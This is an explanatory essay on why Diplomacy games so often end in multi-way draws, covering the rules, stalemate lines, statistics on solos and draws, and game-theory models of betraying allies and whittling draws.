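# Why negotiation games without binding promises often end in multi-way draws

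## How does Diplomacy work, and what is a draw in it?

Diplomacy, which Allan B. Calhamer finished designing in 1954, is a board game in which seven players struggle for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. It uses no dice or cards. Before every turn the players negotiate, and they may make each other promises that nothing obliges them to keep. Only one player can win, but many games end in a draw, in which the surviving players agree to stop and share the result. When three or more players share it, the game has ended in a multi-way draw.

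### Orders and support

Each player takes one of seven powers: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players use a country's name for the person playing it, so "France" below means the French player. The map has 75 provinces, counting seas, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and the other twelve start neutral. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, lets a power keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. Once the neutral centres have been divided up, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player. A player who reaches 18 centres, more than half, wins outright, which is called a solo.

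All players move at the same time. After negotiating, each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, then all players reveal their orders together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. A fleet can also carry an army across water.

The support order matters most, because all units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a single unit can't push another out. It needs a second unit to give up its own move and support it. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, which is empty, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. That is one against one, so both armies bounce back. If France also orders its army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris, it is two against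 one and France gets in. Germany can't prevent this alone, but Italy can help by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont. Even if that attack fails, it cuts the support, and France is back to one against one.

A player may support another player's unit as easily as their own, so it can take three countries to settle who gets one empty province. Each player starts with only three or four of the 22 units on the board, which gives them a strong reason to seek allies. Anthony and colleagues go further, writing that the game's design makes it impossible to win without help from other players.

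### Promises, and how a game ends

In face-to-face games, players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one, often in private groups of two or three. They may bargain, threaten, spread rumours or sign treaties, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Renegade Game Studios uses a lie to teach the movement rules. In its example, the Russian player tells Germany that he will move his army out of Prussia. Germany believes him and orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. The Russian army stays put, so neither German unit can move, and Germany has wasted a turn and has no recourse.

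Calhamer, who designed the game, writes in *The Roots of Diplomacy* that the freedom to deceive "came up almost incidentally", because it was realistic and by far the most workable rule. Holding players to their alliances would have required bringing in the whole of contract law, as some inventors of variants later discovered. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) separates press games, in which players exchange private messages, from no-press games, in which they can communicate only through their moves. Players also call no-press games gunboat.

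Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), players can agree to end the game at any point before someone wins. Everyone who still has pieces on the board then shares equally in the draw, so a player with one centre gets the same share as a player with fifteen. The 2023 edition keeps this rule and adds two optional endings, a turn limit and a time limit, under which the player with the most centres wins.

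A draw needs every survivor's approval, according to The Diplomatic Pouch's *Draws* (1993), a help file for the program that ran games by email. The default setting is "Draws Include All Survivors", though a variant lets a survivor give up their share. Because approval must be unanimous, any survivor who sees a chance to win can and will veto a draw. In one game described in The Diplomatic Pouch, a web magazine for players, Russia, Austria and Turkey had together overrun most of the board when Austria and Turkey proposed a three-way draw. Russia vetoed it and tried to win alone, and France, the only other survivor, agreed to act as its puppet. With the French centres, Russia would have had 16, so Austria and Turkey had to work out a defence against their former ally.

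In *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974), Calhamer defended giving even a tiny power a full share of a draw. He argued that any surviving player might conceivably win if play went on, whereas an eliminated player can't. A large power that resents the small one can refuse the draw for a few moves and try to eliminate it. If that fails, the small power must have a strong position, a protector, or attackers who can't agree on who gets the spoils. The equal share also gives the weakest player a reason to keep fighting, which the larger defenders need because that player's collapse may let the leader win.

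### Stalemate lines

A stalemate line is a set of positions that, once properly defended, no attack from the other side can break. The support rule makes such lines possible. If the defenders of a province can always match the largest force that could reach it, the province never falls, and a chain of such provinces from one edge of the board to another protects everything behind it. According to Walker's *The Gamer's Guide To Diplomacy*, players published the first known examples in 1966 and found dozens more over the following years.

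The main line runs from St Petersburg in the north-east to the Mid-Atlantic in the south-west. In the middle it leans on Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Agar, in *The Curse of Stalemate Lines*, builds it one unit at a time, on the assumption that the southern and eastern side has no fleet in northern waters. Here is his version, with the provinces from which an attack can come:

| Province to hold | Support comes from | Attackers can come from |
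|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | Norway | Moscow, Livonia |
| Berlin | Baltic Sea | Prussia, Silesia |
| Munich | Kiel, Ruhr | Silesia, Bohemia, Tyrolia |
| Marseilles | Gascony | Piedmont, Gulf of Lyon |
| Spain | Portugal | Gulf of Lyon, Western Mediterranean |
| Mid-Atlantic | North Atlantic | Western Mediterranean, North Africa |

Munich is the hardest province to hold. Three enemy armies can reach it, so one can attack with support from the other two, for a strength of three. The army in Munich also has two supporters, which gives it equal strength, and a tie leaves the defender in place. The other rows work the same way with two against two. The supporting units are all behind the line, where the enemy can't attack them to cut their support.

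Those 13 units protect 17 centres: the nine home centres of England, France and Germany, plus Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Belgium, Holland, Spain, Portugal and St Petersburg. The other 17 centres are on the far side. A power that holds every centre on its own side is therefore one short of a solo, and must cross the line before somebody closes it. For *The Great Stalemate Line*, Asal searched a database of finished games in 2002. Of 158 two-way draws, 49 ended with the centres split exactly along this line. Of 1,840 solos, about a third went to a player who held every centre on one side and had broken through to the other. His draw figures cover only games with two players left. In a larger draw, he writes, the players on one side must act like a single nation, which he considers very difficult.

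A stalemate line that protects fewer than 17 centres can't stop a single player, who can collect 18 elsewhere. But it can stop an alliance, as Berch explains in *Stalemate Lines*. In Walker's example, England is reduced to four centres, with three fleets blocking the way out of the Mediterranean. Two southern powers hold the other 30, say 15 each. Neither can take anything from England, so neither can win without attacking the other. England therefore has a good deal to bargain with, despite its few centres. Berch adds that a third player's line may stop two allies who sincerely meant to split the board 17–17, and they then have to choose a new goal, which may well be victory at the other's expense.

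Holding a stalemate line against a single leader usually takes several players, called the stopping coalition, who must act together to keep the leader from winning. The map makes this defence possible, but the players still have to agree to it. Calhamer describes players who have fought each other all game, whose units often point the wrong way, and who now have to expose their territory to one another. He writes that they almost always accept the alliance too late.

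He also describes a postal game in which they were in time. Three players were left, with 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player on 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one centre, but cared only for a win or a draw. The player on 6 would have liked second place but could not reach it, because any attack on the player on 11 would have let the leader win at once. The two joined forces and got a three-way draw.

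### What Calhamer designed, and what he thought best play would bring

Calhamer wanted this kind of ending to be possible. In 1945 he had read an article in *Life* magazine about the Congress of Vienna and the century that followed it. The article argued that several great powers of roughly equal strength offer the best guarantee of peace, because whenever one or two turn aggressive, the rest can unite against them. He thought this would make a good game, whether or not it was true of the real world.

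Calhamer also drew on the card game Hearts. He and his friends noticed that it went best when everyone played against the leader and players who tied for first place shared the tie equally. People who didn't see this played for second place, which spoiled the contest and usually hurt their own results. He reasoned that if players could negotiate, the others would have a chance to change such a person's mind, and failing to do so would be part of the game.

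In 1974 he wrote that the game is "probably a draw with best play" from the overwhelming majority of positions that players actually reach. Agar similarly thinks one can make a strong case that a well-played game should never produce an outright winner. He attributes this to the board.

People who knew the game very well made these judgements, but nobody has proved them. Brute calculation won't do it, because Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are about 10<sup>900</sup> possible lines of play, against 10<sup>123</sup> for chess. A deeper difficulty is that "best play" is harder to define than in chess, where there are two players and whatever one gains the other loses. With seven players, Austria's best move depends on whom Italy and Russia choose to trust, and several different patterns of trust may each be stable. Calhamer's claim is plausible for positions in which a coalition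 can still close a stalemate line, but it leaves open whether sensible players will form the coalition.

### Four terms from game theory

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose a leader in the east has 17 centres and attacks every season, while England and France together hold the main stalemate line. The leader can't break through with any orders. If France moves its army out of Gascony to take something from England, Marseilles falls, the leader reaches 18 and France gets nothing. No player gains by changing strategy alone, so the position can stay the same until all three agree to a draw.

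A game can have several equilibria, and equilibrium selection is how players come to play one of them. A few turns earlier, the line still had a gap at the Mid-Atlantic. England has a fleet in the English Channel, France has one in Brest, and the leader is about to enter the Mid-Atlantic with a strength of two. The leader bounces if France moves in with England's support, or if England moves in with France's. Both plans are equilibria. But if both players move, each arrives with a strength of one and the leader gets through. The leader also gets through if each supports a move that the other never ordered. England and France therefore have to choose the same plan, and knowing that good plans exist isn't enough to ensure that they do.

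The obvious remedy is for France to tell England, "I'll move, you support". This is cheap talk, meaning a non-binding message that has no direct effect on payoffs. Russia's promise to leave Prussia was also cheap talk, but Russia meant to deceive Germany, whereas France wants England to believe the truth.

A constant-sum game is one in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The centres themselves behave this way once the neutral ones have gone, since there are always 34 to go round. The result of the game does too, under the usual reading of the draw rule. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call it draw-size scoring: a solo is worth 1 and everyone else gets 0, while in a draw each of the n survivors gets 1/n. A solo adds up to 1. A draw adds up to

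n × (1/n) = 1

whatever n is. (They also describe a rival rule that weights the shares by centres.) Gray and colleagues call Diplomacy zero-sum, which is the same property on a shifted scale: subtract 1/7 from everybody's score and the total is always 0.

A draw therefore divides the same single point among more players, with none of it lost. If two players who could take a three-way draw instead eliminate the third and then draw, each gets 1/2 rather than 1/3, and the 1/6 that each gains comes from the third player's 1/3. A constant sum would make a two-player game pure conflict, but with seven players any two can gain together as long as someone else loses, which makes alliances worthwhile even though there is only one point to win.

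The sum stays constant only if the players care only about points. In 1974, Calhamer was arguing with people who thought a strong second place was better than a draw. Suppose such a player values second place behind a solo at 0.4. A solo is then worth 1.4 in total, while a three-way draw is still worth 1. The player prefers second place to a one-third share of a draw, and so has no reason to join the coalition to stop the solo.

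## How often do games end in a multi-way draw?

About half of Diplomacy games end in a draw, and most of those draws are multi-way. The other half end in a solo win. The share of draws ranges from roughly 40% to 60% across sets of records, depending on who was playing and which games the compiler kept.

### Solos and draws, with and without talk

In *The Statistician* (2007), Burton counted the results of 10,953 games on the standard map, grouped by how freely the players could communicate. Solo wins ended 52.1% of all games, 58.8% of the 4,878 no-press games, in which players couldn't talk, and 46.7% of the 5,492 full-press games. Draws therefore made up 41.2% of no-press games and 53.3% of full-press games.

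The gap is twelve points, and with samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two. Another 583 games allowed only restricted messages, and 46.7% of those ended in a solo, the same as with full press. Limited messaging may affect the solo rate as much as full press does, although this group is small and mixes several formats.

Three of the seven powers account for almost all of the gap. France won 13.0% of the no-press games but only 7.7% of the full-press ones, while Turkey fell from 10.1% to 6.8% and Germany from 9.7% to 6.5%. Austria's rate stayed the same, and Russia's rose from 7.0% to 8.3%. Talk seems to help players stop certain leaders and to help at least one power win, though Burton didn't test either idea. If talk simply made everyone more peaceful, every power would probably win less often.

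Newer figures show a gap in the same direction, though its size varies a lot. In December 2020 a player who posts as teccles searched the results on webDiplomacy, a site for playing online, and reported them in the thread *How often do games draw?*. Under draw-size scoring, 42.2% of press games (5,370 of 12,725) ended in a solo, against 44% of gunboat games, a gap of less than two percentage points. Under an older scoring rule the gap was about five and a half percentage points. It was nearly twelve, much like Burton's, among draw-size games in which each player had staked more than 100 of the site's points, but that sample included only 281 press games.

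Burton didn't separate games by scoring rule, which itself has a large effect on how often they end in draws, so teccles's comparison of games under one rule is better. So there is good evidence that games with talk end in draws more often, but no good evidence for any particular figure.

### How many players share a draw

Burton didn't break the draws down by size, but Nelson did in *The Endgame in Diplomacy* (1996), for part of a database of 260 internet games. Of these, 105 ended in a win, 39 in a two-way draw and 68 in a three-way draw. The remaining 48 must have been draws among four or more players. In total, 116 games (45%) ended in a multi-way draw, slightly more than the 40% that ended in a win.

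Nelson also counted how many players had gone out by the time of each win. Setting those figures beside the draws gives the following:

| Players left at the end | Games won | Games drawn | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 | 39 | 89% |
| Three | 37 | 68 | 65% |
| Four or more | 63 | 48 | 43% |

Most wins came while at least four players were still on the board. This fits a claim by Van Belle, who took part in the discussion Nelson summarised. He thought a game that gets down to three players "almost always ends in a draw", and a game with four does so much less often.

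To check the claim, Nelson estimated what happens once three players remain. He counted 143 games as having reached that stage: 68 three-way draws, 39 two-way draws and 36 wins. Dividing each by 143 gives:

- three-way draw: 47.55%
- two-way draw: 27.27%
- win: 25.17%

About three in four of these games ended in a draw, which is a strong tendency but falls short of "almost always".

For this estimate, Nelson assumed that every survivor shared in every draw, as the house rules specified, so a three-way draw means three survivors. He also assumed that every game that ended with two players had three at some earlier point, which is almost certainly true. He counted only wins by the rulebook, which leaves out six games that ended by concession with three players left. Including them raises the share of wins to 28%.

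Van Belle pointed out a more serious weakness in Nelson's data, which showed how many players were left at the end of each game but not how many were left a year earlier. Suppose a leader takes the 18th centre and eliminates the fourth player in the same year. Nelson's method counts this as a win from a three-player position, even though the game ended before three players had anything to decide. Correcting for such cases would lower the share of wins from three-player positions and make a draw among the last three look even more likely.

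A year earlier, Self had counted a larger set of 635 completed games in *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy*, nearly all run since 1991 by the programs that handled play by email. Almost exactly half ended in a solo win. Among the draws, three-way results were much more common than two-way ones, and two games ended in a draw among all seven players. The seven most common groups of survivors account for about a quarter of the draws. Five of these groups were trios, with 58 games in total, and two were pairs, with 25.

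England and France shared 17 of those 25 two-way draws. This is surprising because Ledder and Povisils spent several days looking for a way to divide the board so that England and France could each hold 17 centres against the other, and found none (*Stable Two-Way Draws in Standard Diplomacy*, 2001). A draw between England and France works only if both players are committed to it.

Norman writes in *How to Achieve a 2-Way Draw* (2010) that most of the two-way draws he had seen came about because the other survivors, sure they would lose, voted themselves out of the draw. Some came from friendly allies, where one player reached 17 centres and then helped the other catch up. Very few came from two players who would both have taken a solo if they could.

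The first kind is possible only where the rules let a draw leave out a survivor. The Diplomatic Pouch explains that in email games of this type, each player submitted a list of the powers they would accept in a draw, and the largest draw that everybody accepted went through. A recorded two-way draw may have had three or four survivors, so counts of two-way draws probably overstate how often two ambitious players reach 17–17. Ledder and Povisils mention a no-press tournament in 2000 with 4 two-way draws in just over 80 games, about 5%, compared with 15% in Nelson's database.

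Draws among four or more players are common in newer data. *No Press Diplomacy* describes a dataset of 156,468 games, much larger than any of the others. Solo wins made up 39.9% of results and draws made up 60.1%, but the paper doesn't separate the results by press. Draws included about 4.5 players on average, calculated by adding up the share of games in which each of the seven powers took part in a draw and dividing the total by 60.1%.

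In 2021, a player posted the results of 37,831 ranked webDiplomacy games in the thread *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* The same calculation for these games gives an average of about 3.5 players per draw, and about 59% of the games ended in a solo. Neither source breaks down the draws by size, so the figures showing that three-way draws outnumber two-way ones are mostly from the 1990s. Experienced players on webDiplomacy still describe three- and four-way draws as the norm, though.

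### Why the counts disagree

The last two datasets probably overlap, since researchers have to request the larger one from webDiplomacy's moderators, but their solo rates differ by nearly twenty percentage points. The smaller set contains only ranked games, and the player who collected it no longer remembered all the selection criteria. Selection criteria are also easy to miss in *Gunboat Stats* (RoganJosh, 2020), a set of charts based on 15,000 games. It excludes every game that had ended by autumn 1905, which RoganJosh mentioned only in the discussion below the charts.

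Solos are more common when players drop out or miss turns, because their neighbours can take their centres and a leader may reach 18 without outwitting anybody. Burton excluded games with special rules for absent players, but a player can still lose interest under ordinary rules. Beginners also make solos more common, because they may not know how to build a stalemate line or when to start. Solos are much rarer in webDiplomacy's high-stakes games, which probably have fewer beginners.

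Dropouts can't explain all the solos, however. One player in *How often do games draw?* recalled that around 2015 about 60% of the site's games ended in a solo, even after excluding those with missed turns. Strong players win solos too. Another player reported that the site's ten top-rated players had won 28% of their games on average and drawn 47.5%. That win rate is twice the one in seven that an average player would win if every game ended in a solo, though the figures don't show how strong their opponents were.

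Lack of time makes draws more likely, especially in face-to-face play. One player in *How often do games draw?* described a game at the 2019 Carnage tournament where everyone else at the table voted for a draw in the game year 1904, after about two hours. Another game there ended in a draw in 1903. Zvi, a commenter on Alexander's *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* (2010), says one common way for a game to go wrong is that the players run out of time after the opening or middle game, and often settle for a four- or five-way draw.

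Tournament records fit this description. The World Diplomacy Database covers 11,381 tournament and league boards played since 1975. In each year from 2003 to 2024, between 19.5% and 28.6% of the powers had been eliminated by the end of the game, an average of at most two of the seven. A typical tournament game therefore stops with five or more players on the board. If they share a draw, it will be a large one, but it may have nothing to do with a coalition holding off a leader, because a game that stops in game year 1904 may not have a leader yet.

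Online players also seem to stop early, even though they don't have to leave a venue by a set time. Burton found that draws and solos had about the same median length. He had expected draws to take longer, because a player who has just failed to win tends to keep trying for years of game time after the others have completed a stalemate line. He concluded that players must be agreeing to some draws well before they have to, and suspected that some give up on a solo too soon or accept a draw among many players when they could fight for one with fewer.

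Another problem with comparing press and no-press games is that the players chose their format. People who like gunboat may be keener to win solo than people who like negotiating, or less willing to spend weeks defending a line. Burton's no-press games also lasted longer, with a median of 14 game-years against 11 with full press, which he attributed to allies having to guess each other's moves. Players without messages can still propose a draw, for instance by ordering an impossible convoy to Switzerland, but they can't argue for it or explain to a reluctant neighbour which fleet has to move.

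None of these counts comes from an experiment that randomly assigned players from the same pool to the two formats, which would be needed to separate the effect of talking from the effect of liking to talk.

Solo rates also change over time. When teccles split webDiplomacy's press games under a single scoring rule into an earlier and a later half, the solo rate was around 70% in the first half and 50% in the second. The scoring rule can't explain the drop, and teccles didn't know what did. A rate from one site in one decade is therefore a poor guide to how the game naturally ends.

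Three patterns need explaining. About half of games end in a draw, even though any player would rather win alone. Three-way draws are more common than two-way draws, even though each player would get more from a two-way draw. Players also draw more often when they can talk, even though nothing they tell each other is binding.

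## When does betraying an ally pay?

Players call a surprise attack on an ally a "stab." The attacker may hope to win alone, or may only want to share a draw with fewer survivors. Under draw-size scoring, players can calculate how likely either plan must be to succeed before it is better than not attacking.

### Trying for a solo

Take a player who could have an n-way draw now, worth 1/n, but is thinking of attacking an ally to win outright. Let p be the chance that this works. If failure means losing everything, the attempt is worth p on average, so it pays if

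p > 1/n

To break even, a player who betrays an ally to try for a solo win needs a one-in-three chance of success when the alternative is a three-way draw, and a one-in-five chance when it is a five-way draw. The required chance falls because each player's share is smaller in a larger draw, so the player gives up less by trying to win alone.

Failure often costs less than everything. The ally may hold out, the others may close a stalemate line, and the survivors may then agree to the draw they could have had before. Let r be the chance that a failed attempt ends this way. The attempt is now worth p + (1 − p) × r/n, and it pays if

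p > (1 − r)/(n − r)

With three players and r = 1/2, the threshold drops from 33% to 20%. At r = 0.9 it is just under 5%, and at r = 1 any chance of a solo win is worth taking.

A leader stuck at a stalemate line is often close to r = 1. In *How often do games draw?*, RoganJosh points out that such a leader can back off and try again for the solo without risk. Another player there, swordsman3003, says he has won games that others would have voted to draw. The players holding the line are in the opposite position, since a failed attack on a partner may let the leader win.

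These thresholds are based on average points, so they suit a player who doesn't mind risk. In *A Myth Defended* (1974), Pulsipher considers a choice between seven seven-way draws and one win with six losses. Both total one point, so the choice falls exactly on the 1/n line. He argues that a perfect player takes the draws, because game theory defines such a player as one who makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. He expected Edi Birsan, whose theory he was attacking, to prefer the win and six losses. Pulsipher had more draws per win than Birsan, and fewer losses, which fitted the advice each gave.

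A player as cautious as Pulsipher will turn down many stabs that would raise their score on average. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on a Diplomacy blog, describes this as normal under draw-size scoring. Players who can count on at least a four-way draw avoid risky strategies and seldom break an alliance to try for a solo. The series gives no counts of how often this happens, but a player who expects a decent score from most games has a reason to avoid gambling.

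### Cutting a partner out of the draw

Now suppose three players are holding a line against a leader, and two of them consider eliminating the third. Players call this whittling the draw. If it works, each attacker's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If it goes wrong, the leader breaks through and they get nothing. With q as the chance of success, the attempt is worth q/(n − 1), so it pays if

q > (n − 1)/n

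The threshold chance of success is 75% for going from four players to three, and 80% for going from five to four. It is high because each attacker risks a whole share to gain a small part of another. With four players, each attacker could gain 1/12 or lose 1/4, which is three times as much.

Some attempts at whittling fail and leave the draw as it was. These don't affect the average, so whittling is worthwhile only if its successes outnumber the times it gives the leader the win by more than three to one with four players, or four to one with five. RoganJosh thinks most players don't realise this.

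*How often do games draw?* gives an example in which the leader must guess the defenders' moves correctly to break through, with an even chance of being right each time. The smaller players shouldn't whittle if the leader needs only one correct guess. They break even if the leader needs two in a row, and they should whittle if the leader needs three or more. The table shows the calculation for a four-way draw and repeats it for a five-way draw.

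| Guesses the leader must get right | Leader wins | Attackers' average share, four to three (0.250 if they don't try) | Attackers' average share, five to four (0.200 if they don't try) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Two | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Three | 1/8 | 0.292 | 0.219 |

With five players, two guesses are no longer enough to break even. The example also assumes that the smaller players have no chance of a solo. If they do have a chance, RoganJosh agrees that they should play on.

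He adds that in gunboat it usually depends on one or two guesses, so his motto is never to whittle there. With press, he thinks the attackers can usually coordinate and make the whittle safe. teccles disagrees on a later page of *How often do games draw?*, saying that press makes whittling much riskier because the target can insist that partners keep only the bare minimum of units nearby. Neither player has counted such cases.

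The player swordsman3003 objects to the whole calculation because he says the risk is subjective when he is betting on his own skill and not on dice. Skill affects q, but q still has to exceed 75%. A player who overrates their skill will whittle too often, and RoganJosh says he has seen more attempts fail than succeed.

A more serious challenge comes from a model of power struggles inside a junta. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, start with three people who share power and may fight over it. If the attackers' combined strength is a and the defenders' is b, the attackers win with probability

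a<sup>α</sup>/(a<sup>α</sup> + b<sup>α</sup>)

where α sets how much strength matters. When two of three equals attack the third, they win with probability 2<sup>α</sup>/(2<sup>α</sup> + 1). At α = 2 that is 80%. Each attacker then has half of what is left, whether they share it or fight over it, so the attack is worth 0.4 on average. Peace is worth 1/3.

The whittling threshold for three players is 2/3, and equal attackers pass it whenever α is above 1. Polborn and Polborn find that three-way sharing is rarely stable, and only when all three players differ greatly in power and the results of fights are neither too predictable nor too random.

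A Diplomacy player can betray a fellow attacker on any turn, while the ally's units are directed elsewhere. In their model, two attackers can't turn on each other until they have dealt with their victim, so the result may not carry over to Diplomacy, where it would imply that three-way draws should be rare.

### A three-player model

In *Diplomacy and Game Theory*, Rosen models this temptation with three players, A, B and C, who are in equally good positions and choose their orders at the same time. Each can hold, attack both of the others, or attack one while supporting the other's attack on that player.

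An attack is worth 1 point. It is worth 2 more if another player supports it, and 1 less if the victim attacks back. The victim loses whatever the attacker gains, so this too is a constant-sum game.

Attacking both rivals is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. Attacking a rival who isn't attacking you earns at least 1 point, and attacking one who is attacking you takes 1 point off their attack, which is just as good. Supporting another player earns you nothing that turn. If all three players attack both rivals, every attack is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so everyone ends up with 0.

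A and B can do better as allies. Each attacks C and supports the other's attack, while C attacks both of them. A's and B's attacks are each worth 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. C's two attacks have no support and are worth nothing. A and B each get 2, and C gets −4.

If B betrays A by attacking both rivals while A keeps to the deal, B's attack on C still has A's support and is worth 2. B's attack on A, who isn't attacking back, is worth 1. A's attack on C has lost B's support and is worth 0. In total, A gets −1, B gets 3 and C gets −2. Rosen first gives the payoffs as 0, 3 and −3, which doesn't follow from his rule, but he gives the correct figures for the same orders later in the article.

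The table lists the points for A, B and C in that order, with C attacking both throughout.

| | B keeps the alliance | B attacks both |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the alliance** | 2, 2, −4 | −1, 3, −2 |
| **A attacks both** | 3, −1, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |

B gains 1 point by attacking A, whether or not A is loyal. The same is true for A, but if both attack, they get 0 instead of 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. When one of them cheats, C loses only half as much as when both are loyal, so C has a reason to encourage cheating.

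Rosen then changes the model so that C is about to win the whole game and needs only a result better than −3. If B betrays A now, C gets −2 and wins, so B's 3 points are worthless. A and B can therefore cooperate even if there is only one turn. By Rosen's own figures, all-out attack is still an equilibrium, though he concludes that it no longer is. If B attacks both rivals, C gets at least −2 and wins whatever A does, so A gains nothing by changing only its own move. The danger of C winning the game makes it possible for A and B to trust each other, but each still has to expect the other to cooperate.

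### What changes when the game goes on

Diplomacy lasts many turns, so a betrayer has to think about what the others will do next. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a point next turn is worth compared with a point now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another turn. If both allies stay loyal, each gets 2 points a turn, worth 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d) in total.

Suppose B's betrayal brings back the war of all against all. B gets 3 now and 0 from then on, so B stays loyal if

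2/(1 − d) ≥ 3, which means d ≥ 1/3

Suppose instead that A and C unite against B. B gets 3 now and then loses 4 every turn, so B stays loyal if

2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 − 4d/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 1/7

An alliance can then survive even if the players see only one chance in seven of another turn.

C could also team up with B against A, in which case B gets 3 now and 2 on every later turn. That beats loyalty at any value of d. So the third player is what deters betrayal most strongly, but only if B expects that player to side with the victim. (When only two players are left, nobody can play this part.)

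In the model, C gets 2 from an alliance with either A or B, so it has no reason to prefer one of them. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) gives an example in which the third player does have a preference. Ann, Bella and Carol choose each month which two of them will share a room. Bella gets 2 from sharing with Ann, 3 from sharing with Carol and 1 from being alone. Carol would rather share with Ann than with Bella. If Bella leaves Ann for Carol, she gets 3 for one month, but from the next month on Carol shares with Ann and Bella is alone. Bella therefore doesn't gain by leaving if d is at least 1/2.

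In Diplomacy, the third player's choice is harder to predict. B has just shown that B's promises are unreliable, but A may have lost too many units to be much use as an ally.

Ali and Liu also give a reason to doubt the figure of 1/3. They look for arrangements that no group of players would gain by abandoning together, and find that punishments that treat everyone alike usually fail this test. In one such punishment, a permanent war of all against all, everyone gets 0, but any two players could leave together and get 2 each. Once B has broken the alliance, a new alliance is therefore more likely than endless war, and B's later payoff depends on whether B is in it.

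Players described this deterrent long before anyone modeled it. Pulsipher wrote in 1974 that with three players left, nobody dares attack another, because the third could take advantage of both and win. Birsan took the same view in *The Odd Theory*, published the same year, but he and Pulsipher disagreed about how many players would share a perfectly played draw.

Players also punish betrayal even when doing so hurts them. Hucknall, in *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw*, complains that people won't forgive a stab from earlier in the game, or even from a different game. When a leader later comes close to winning, the players who should be working together refuse to, and they all lose. An attacker can therefore miss out on a draw in the tenth year because of a stab that seemed low-risk in the third.

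The repeated model leaves out two things that make betrayal more tempting. First, its payoffs are the same every turn, whereas in a real game a good stab may cripple the victim or win outright, so the attacker has less reason to fear retaliation. Second, the model has no fixed last turn. If everyone knows which turn is the last, all three players attack on it because there is no later turn in which to be punished. Loyalty on the turn before then earns no reward, so they attack on that turn too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The turn limit in the 2023 rules creates this problem, though real players may not reason that far back.

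Repetition also adds equilibria. With one turn and nobody about to win, the model has only one, in which everybody attacks everybody. With many turns, that standoff is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to stop. But if d is at least 1/7 and players expect the other two to unite against any traitor, each possible alliance (A and B, A and C, or B and C) is also an equilibrium. That makes at least four, and the payoffs don't favour any pair.

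### Threatening to throw the game

A player with two or three centres can't punish a traitor by taking territory, but may still be able to let the leader win. Woo, in *A General Theory of Late Middlegame and Endgame Strategy*, thinks this is how weak players get into draws. Once a stalemate line has stopped the leader, everyone behind it keeps their place in the draw by tacitly threatening to let the leader through (what players call "throwing the game") if their partners try to eliminate them.

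The threat works only if the line can't hold without the player who makes it. Woo therefore advises weak players to hold part of the smallest line that stops the leader, even if this means giving up centres on the far side. Weak players should also want the leader to grow quickly, since their partners then have less time to get rid of them. The stronger partners want the leader to grow slowly for the same reason. The leader and the weakest players can therefore end up in an odd temporary alliance.

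Holding a key position may not be enough to keep a weak player in the game until a draw. One player in *How often do games draw?* thought a France reduced to Spain and Portugal would survive into a draw, because those two centres are a key part of the main stalemate line. Another replied that France rarely survives, and does so only when the other players care more about fair play than about their score.

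*Lecture #16*, a strategy lesson on the site PlayDiplomacy, describes how the threat works when three players remain. If two of them attack the third, the victim can threaten to give the game to whichever attacker is less aggressive. Neither attacker wants to be the more aggressive one, so both have a reason to leave the victim alone.

Under draw-size scoring, a player who is about to be eliminated gets 0 whether or not they throw the game. The partners therefore can't predict from the score what the player will do. They will leave the player alone if they expect a thrown game and attack otherwise.

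A weak player who still has some hope of sharing in a draw loses something by throwing the game. Someone with a 40% chance of keeping a place in a four-way draw gives up an expected score of 0.1. By the time that hope is gone, the partners may have taken the provinces that made the threat work. So the threat is hardest to believe early on, when it would be most effective.

The partners don't have to be sure this will happen, though. Whittling from four players to three needs a 75% chance of success, so it isn't worthwhile if they see more than a 25% chance that the target will throw the game and the leader will win as a result. With five players, that threshold falls to 20%.

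Draw-size scoring also leaves out some reasons to carry out the threat. Rosen's list of standard preferences ranks survival above elimination, even when another player wins. A doomed player with those preferences gains from a leader's offer to spare them, so the threat becomes fully credible. Ledder and Povisils say losing players do tend to prefer conceding a solo to being eliminated.

Revenge is another reason. Birsan says in *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School* that many players would rather be eliminated from a game that somebody wins than from one that ends in a draw without them. He explains how a leader can use this when the board is split 15-10-3-3-2-1. The leader first encourages the player with ten centres to cut the small players out of the draw, then truthfully tells the small players what their big ally is planning. If the first victim won't change sides, the leader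 goes to the next and points to what has just happened.

A player may also throw one game to be safer in later ones, since a player known for throwing games is dangerous to attack. RoganJosh warns that small partners may throw games to someone else if they are playing with a known whittler, rather than wait to be cut out of the draw. This deterrent works only among people who expect to meet again or hear about each other, and it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate how vengeful they are.

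Players do carry out the threat to throw the game. Woo writes that among experts, a solo more often comes from somebody throwing the game after another player's diplomatic mistake than from tactical force. Some players make these mistakes because they think the threat is a bluff, and others because they would rather lose than give in to it. One gunboat player in *How often do games draw?* says the only solos in their games come from blunders or from players who were about to be cut out of the draw. RoganJosh has seen players throw games because they wrongly believed their partners were about to attack them. These are all players' recollections, and nobody has counted how often a doomed player could throw a game but doesn't.

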